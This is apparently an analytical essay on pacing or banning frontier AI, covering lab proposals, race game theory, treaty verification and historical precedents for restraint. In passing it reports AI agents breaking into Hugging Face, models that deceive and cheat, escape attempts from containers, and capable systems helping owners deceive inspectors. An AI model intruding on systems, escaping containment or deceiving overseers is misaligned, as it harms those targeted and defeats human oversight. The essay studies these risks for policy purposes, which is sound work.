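The July statement calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, for use if needed, but it sets no condition that would trigger their use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, defends this vagueness on the grounds that people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree to develop the tools, and that it will be too late to start once they are needed. The vagueness probably also explains why so many people signed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, for instance, thinks the world may urgently want a slowdown or even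 an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed is against stopping.

### Who would decide

Companies already have some triggers of their own, but the events of July showed that a company that judges for itself whether it has to stop has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises that if it ever reaches the top tier of risk, called "critical", it will halt development and improve its controls before continuing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that tier. At the time of the report, OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model involved but had not confirmed whether the incident was critical.

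As a first step, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

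Anthropic committed only to the first step, and it has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The evaluators will also monitor figures like those the company has started to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's research that AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Evaluators can tell the public that a company is going too fast, but Amodei's description gives them no power to slow it down.

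In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slowdown, the company was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help whichever company is ahead. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone outside the industry set the pace.

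Many people in the industry want that too. Nolan reports that no single company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them. But by one count, the July signatories made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, though senior people were more likely to sign.

Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) explains that the law would set a minimum that American states could exceed. Obeying it would not protect a company from being sued for harm it had caused.

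The US government has already held models back without such a law. During the summer, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these decisions as made with few rules and little transparency. They show that a government can act quickly when it wants to. But they restricted who could use finished models, whereas pacing would have to limit training and research inside the companies.

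Aguirre thinks a prohibition by a single national government would not be enough, because a developer could avoid it by moving to another country. He wants governments to restrain companies, and international agreements to restrain governments.

### A replacement for containment, or time to make it work

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the attack, but more capable, could within 6 to 12 months take over the whole internet by hijacking other people's computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

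He wants to use the extra time to make safeguards work. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the problems that matter. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study these problems. On this view, weaknesses in containment are a reason to go more slowly while people repair them.

The July statement lists developing "security measures" among the reasons for buying time. Soares objects that no human security measure could hold a superintelligence that improves itself, so he sees restraint as a replacement for containment. He says that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, the authorities would close it immediately.

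This is mostly a dispute about facts. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a throw of the dice, and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good enough engineering will suffice.

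Häggström and Amodei also disagree morally, and this matters most when nobody knows who is right about the facts. Häggström thinks developers must show that a system is safe before they build it, so he would stop if the evidence were inconclusive. Amodei would continue on the same evidence, though more slowly, unless he became convinced that the system couldn't be made safe. His other reasons for continuing are AI's benefits, including cures for diseases, and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first.

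OpenAI's position lies between the two. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, which is close to what supporters of a ban believe. They also concede that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control. Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Continuing to build is consistent with putting human control first only if developers can tell, at each threshold, that the next step won't make people lose control.

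Pacing leaves developers as dependent on containment as before. A company that trains a stronger model every year instead of every six months still has to test each one in a container, perhaps more often. But it has more time to learn from one model's escape attempts before it builds the next. A ban on superintelligence would remove the need to contain superintelligent systems, but developers would still have to contain the less capable systems the ban allowed, including any as reckless as Mythos 5.

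Aguirre would go further and use containment to enforce restraint. Many phones already have hardware that refuses unapproved software, and he proposes similar features for AI chips. A chip could be designed to work only in an approved place, or to connect only to a list of approved chips, which would cap the size of the system they formed. It could also limit how fast a model runs, which would help with his worry that people can't keep up. And it could require regular permission to continue, so that a model would stop if permission didn't arrive.

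That last feature reverses the usual shutdown switch, since the model stops if the operators are absent or have lost contact with the machine. But it doesn't help if they see nothing wrong and keep renewing the permission. With these features, a flaw in the chips could also defeat both restraint and containment at once.

### Preparing society for failures

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) put institutional reform and societal resilience first. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They consider resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital that can work from paper records for a week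 is better protected against a rogue AI agent, an ordinary hacker or a power cut.

This approach doesn't need a definition of superintelligence or a measure of capability, and it doesn't assume that containment will work. An organisation can start on it without waiting for its rivals or for an international agreement. The summer's incidents give it some support. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests. There is still plenty of room for improvement, though. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations its models had entered, neither had noticed anything.

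Resilience can replace restraint only if society can survive every failure. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, institutions may have time to adapt. But if self-improvement succeeds inside a laboratory, the slowness of hospitals and governments won't hold it back. Paper records would be very useful to a hospital if a swarm of agents took over the internet, as Amodei fears, but useless in the kind of disaster that Soares expects.

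## Whether restraint is itself dependable

A ban on superintelligence would have to hold in every country able to build it, for as long as the danger lasted, against people with strong reasons to break it. Restraint is therefore also a kind of containment, applied to a whole technology instead of a single system. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "containment" in this wider sense in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He argues that societies need to contain AI but have hardly ever contained a technology that was useful and getting cheaper. Even nuclear weapons, the nearest thing to a success, have spread to nine countries.

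### The race as a game

Suppose two developers each choose whether to build a very powerful system or hold back. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them, with the first developer's payoff first:

| | Second holds back | Second builds |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first developer does better by building whether the second holds back (4 rather than 3) or builds (1 rather than 0). The same is true for the second developer, so both build and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the term for the AI companies' position.

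The table leaves out the danger. If a developer expected building alone to bring a disaster worth −10 instead of a win worth 4, it would have no reason to build while the other held back. Restraint would then be stable as long as each developer trusted the other to hold back.

In practice a developer expects some chance of disaster, not a certainty. Let *q* be the chance that building leads to a disaster that costs both sides 10, whoever built the system. A lone builder then expects

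4(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 4 − 14*q*,

which is less than 3 once *q* is above 1/14, or about 7%. If *q* is 20%, the payoffs become:

| | Second holds back | Second builds |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 1.2 |
| First builds | 1.2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

Each developer now does best by copying the other. If its rival holds back, a developer gets 3 by holding back too and 1.2 by building. If its rival builds, it gets −1.2 by building too and −2 by holding back, because the disaster may happen anyway and a builder at least shares in any success.

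Beliefs about containment change the game by changing *q*. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If its container would then fail one time in ten, *q* is 2% and building is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the container would fail half the time, *q* is 10% and mutual restraint is stable. Confidence in containment, even if misplaced, therefore makes restraint harder to maintain. The incidents of 2026 may have made restraint easier, but only among developers who think their own containers are no better than those involved.

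Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, works through similar games and concludes that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race. If building meant certain death, a rival's plans would be no reason to build. Grace points out that people avoid eating sand without a treaty, because nearly everyone knows it is a bad idea. In another of Grace's models, a developer should put everything into safety even though its rival is racing, because half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, and this is worth more than the chance of winning.

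Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from nearly the same table as the first one here but argue that it overstates the payoff for racing. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, equal to that for mutual restraint, because the winner may be unable to dominate the loser, who could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centre. Equal payoffs are a weak basis for a treaty. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race, but it argues that no rival is certain to race and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to do so.

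Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Let *C* be the cost of a catastrophe, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. A state will match its rival's pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*<sup>−*B*</sup>)*P*/0.15 − 1.

Here *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, *B* is the boost in speed from racing, and *P* is the chance that the rival wins if both pause. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with *B* at 1.5, the threshold is about 1.6. By a similar formula, a state would pause even if its rival raced when the cost is above about 8.9. Between the two figures, a state would pause only if it trusted its rival to pause too.

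The model favors pausing alone if extinction is more than nine times as bad as victory is good, and most people would think it is. But a state that "pauses" in the model can still win, with no risk of catastrophe, so pausing there is more like slow and perfectly safe development. A state could not win under a real ban, so the model does not show that countries should adopt one alone. Leaders must also believe in the danger. Roussel and colleagues present summits and new safety institutes as signs that governments increasingly do, but a government gives up much less for these than it would for a pause.

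The developer in second place may be the most likely to break an agreement. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader sometimes pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency in a game of many rounds. The unsafe choice always earns more points in the current round, but the risk of losing everything accumulates. Two players who always play safe expect 59 points each, and two who never do expect 68(1 − *r*) each, where *r* is that risk by the end of the game. Both therefore do worse by never playing safe if *r* is above about 13%.

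### One optimist among many

These games mostly assume that the players agree about the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control, and that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

Such disagreement can undo restraint without any greed or rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who could each take some action that affects everyone. All of them want to act only if the action would do good overall, but their estimates contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* people goes ahead is

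1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The rule for repeated runs of a container applies here too, with people in place of runs. Whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic person's estimate. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the action does one unit of harm and the estimates have a standard deviation of one unit, so the chance that any one person acts, *p*, is about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

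Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and one grazier, Thomas Austin, did. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became the country's most hated pest.

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an immensely powerful bomb possible, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one and told his colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

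Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should treat others' caution as evidence. If only one of four developers thinks a system is safe, that developer should suspect that it has made the largest error. In one of their examples, a person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate of an action's value, but a person who is one of four should act only if the estimate is above 1. This helps only if the optimist is modest enough to follow the advice. The number of developers also matters, since an agreement among five companies has fewer potential optimists than one among 50. If all five rely on the same research, their errors will tend to coincide, which makes a lone optimist less likely but a shared mistake more likely.

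*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the general lesson. The curse is mild when others can reverse the action, but nobody could reverse the release of a hostile superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which everyone must agree and one pessimist can block something good. If lifting a ban on superintelligence required every country's consent, the ban might stay in force long after superintelligence had become safe.

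### What enforcement needs

Inspections can reduce the need for trust by making cheating worth less than restraint. In the first table, when the other developer holds back, a developer gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and a caught cheat gets nothing, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*), which is less than 3 when *d* is above 25%. A container for a dangerous system has to hold almost every time, but inspectors who caught only one cheat in three could still deter a developer with these payoffs. To deter a more optimistic developer, who expected building to be worth 40, they would have to catch more than 92.5% of cheats.

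Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets out what such inspections would involve. (He is not the Barnett who argues against long delays.) Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make virtually all the advanced ones. Smuggled chips may leave no records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand or keep inspectors out of military sites.

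*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find a hidden data centre. Suppliers of specialised parts could disclose their sales, and satellites could take ordinary and infrared pictures. Inspectors could check the design of a declared data centre for secret rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the designs of nuclear plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that rogue data centres will be difficult to detect and recommends tracking the chips instead.

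A government that wanted a slowdown soon could rely on human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read staff messages and work logs. This needs no new technology and would make cheating at a known company much harder, though it would be less effective against a secret military programme.

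Developers could also hide a training run by spreading it over many sites, each too small to need monitoring. Inspectors could look for unusual data traffic between the sites, or governments could limit how much memory an unmonitored group of chips may have. But if thousands of ordinary home computers could do the work together, tracking AI chips would not reveal the run.

More efficient algorithms weaken all these methods. The estimates Barnett cites suggest that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slower rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. At the faster rate, it would need fewer than 30 in two years. A ban that lasted more than a few months would therefore have to restrict research as well.

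The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. The paper cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret by default, no matter who discovered it. Barnett suggests that governments could track the leading researchers, who are still fairly few, and interview them regularly. Monitoring researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

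Restraint is easier to enforce before a dangerous model exists than afterwards, mainly because of the model's weights. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines, and Barnett says nobody has worked out how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Governments that act before a dangerous model exists need to watch only large data centres, but those that act afterwards have to watch small ones too. If somebody has published the weights, it may be too late to stop people from running the model.

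A very capable system could also help its owners deceive inspectors, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that verification able to withstand such an opponent may be very hard to build. Skill at hacking and falsifying data would threaten both containment and treaties, so restraint is not a fully independent layer of defence once such systems exist.

Detecting cheating is not enough if no one responds to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues under which countries would sabotage any rival's project to build superintelligence. They think sabotage could slow AI for a while but would not stop algorithms from improving. If data centres became hard to sabotage, countries would have to threaten missile strikes, which would risk nuclear war. Trade penalties would be safer but might not deter a government that expected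 superintelligence to let it dominate the world.

Countries also have to want the agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals are unlikely to see a deal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. A freeze today would leave American companies ahead, and China might reasonably object. The leading country would also face the problem of convincing others that it won't use AI to dominate them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) offers some hope, since rivals may need this assurance only until the strategic situation changes.

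Barnett's best precedent is the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust. He recommends tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, because nobody will know in advance when it will be too late. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) doubts that a pause will come, because no company or country can risk stopping first. August proposes registering advanced models, requiring incident reports by a legal deadline, and conducting independent audits that cover test environments. These measures would not slow anyone down, but they would provide much of the information a government would need if it later wanted a pause.

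### What the record shows

Suleyman's claim that containment is rare is hard to test, because people tend to forget technologies that nobody built. Matthijs Maas, who studies technology governance, makes this point in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States have pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Elsewhere, Maas describes a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need analysis.

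The list shows that restraint happens, but not how often, because there is no matching list of failures. The reasons for restraint also vary. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting. Treaties, public opinion or concern about risk seem to have been decisive in only a few cases. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can earn money during development by selling each new model.

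Grace is more impressed by how often societies hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear energy, genetic modification and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Such cases are good evidence that societies sometimes resist economic pressure, though the vaccine ban also shows that caution can harm people.

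AI researchers' favorite precedent for restraint is the Asilomar conference. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and scientists largely complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the halt with safety rules, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that the conference recommended that the research continue. No known disaster followed. But the halt lasted only months, and it ended because the scientists had containment they were prepared to trust. So while Asilomar is a good model for a short pause in which developers improve containment, it is a poor model for a ban that has to last because no containment is good enough.

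The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force the same year, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention probably still did some good, since most countries have no such weapons and none openly defends them. But the Soviet case shows how long a powerful state can cheat when nobody has the right to inspect its laboratories, and that a secret programme also risks a containment failure.

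Restraint has held better for human reproductive cloning. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Dozens of countries ban the practice, although the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration in 2005. Grace points out that countries with very different cultures reached much the same position without explicit coordination. But cloning people is risky, repels much of the public and brings little profit or military advantage, so there is little temptation to do it. With the related technology of gene editing, one optimist was enough to break the restraint. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. His prison sentence may have deterred others, but it came too late to prevent the experiment.

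The newest case concerns mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists warned of the danger to living things. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone" agrees nobody should create it. By the logic of the unilateralist's curse, even that much agreement may not be enough, because a single dissenting group could go ahead. It is also hard to decide where research should stop, because mirror molecules may be useful in medicine.

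No one has made a mirror organism, but this is not yet a success for restraint, because no one is able to make one yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra et al., 2026) reports that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years. Scientists have at least warned of the danger early, while there is no product to sell and no industry to defend it. It is too late for that with AI. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

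### The power to enforce a ban

An agreement strong enough to last might itself be dangerous. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, objected to the *Statement on Superintelligence* because he thought stopping everyone from building superintelligence would take a global organisation with practically unchecked power. He also thought the statement was easy to sign only because it left out how a ban would work. He was most troubled by its promise to lift the ban once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, since he could not see how the research needed to reach that point would continue. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had proposed a permanent ban.

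The physicist Max Tegmark replied that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that rules on child labour are far easier to apply. He has a point, since an inspector can see a child in a factory but can't tell whether a training run will produce a superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements on the grounds that they let people discover how many others share their concern, and that detailed plans can come later.

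Barnett's limit on computation is such a plan. Inspectors could apply it without defining superintelligence, and researchers could keep studying existing models. This partly answers Ball's question about safety research, although those models may not show every problem a stronger one would have.

Other critics of Ball responded to the concern about unchecked power by arguing that countries already ban unsafe technologies without a central authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites, but it has no army, and governments decide what to do about its findings. An agency that counted chips could work the same way.

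The longer the ban lasted, the more power the enforcement agency would need. At first it could watch a few large data centres. As algorithms improved, it would have to watch smaller ones and restrict more research, and Barnett concedes that limits based on computation would probably become unworkable if one home graphics card could train a dangerous model. Governments that still wanted a ban would then need something close to the surveillance Ball fears. His objection is therefore much stronger against a ban lasting decades than against one lasting a few years. Ball's alternative could also concentrate power, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence might have more power than any inspector. A treaty that expired unless governments renewed it could guard against a permanent enforcement agency, but each renewal would give them another chance to leave.
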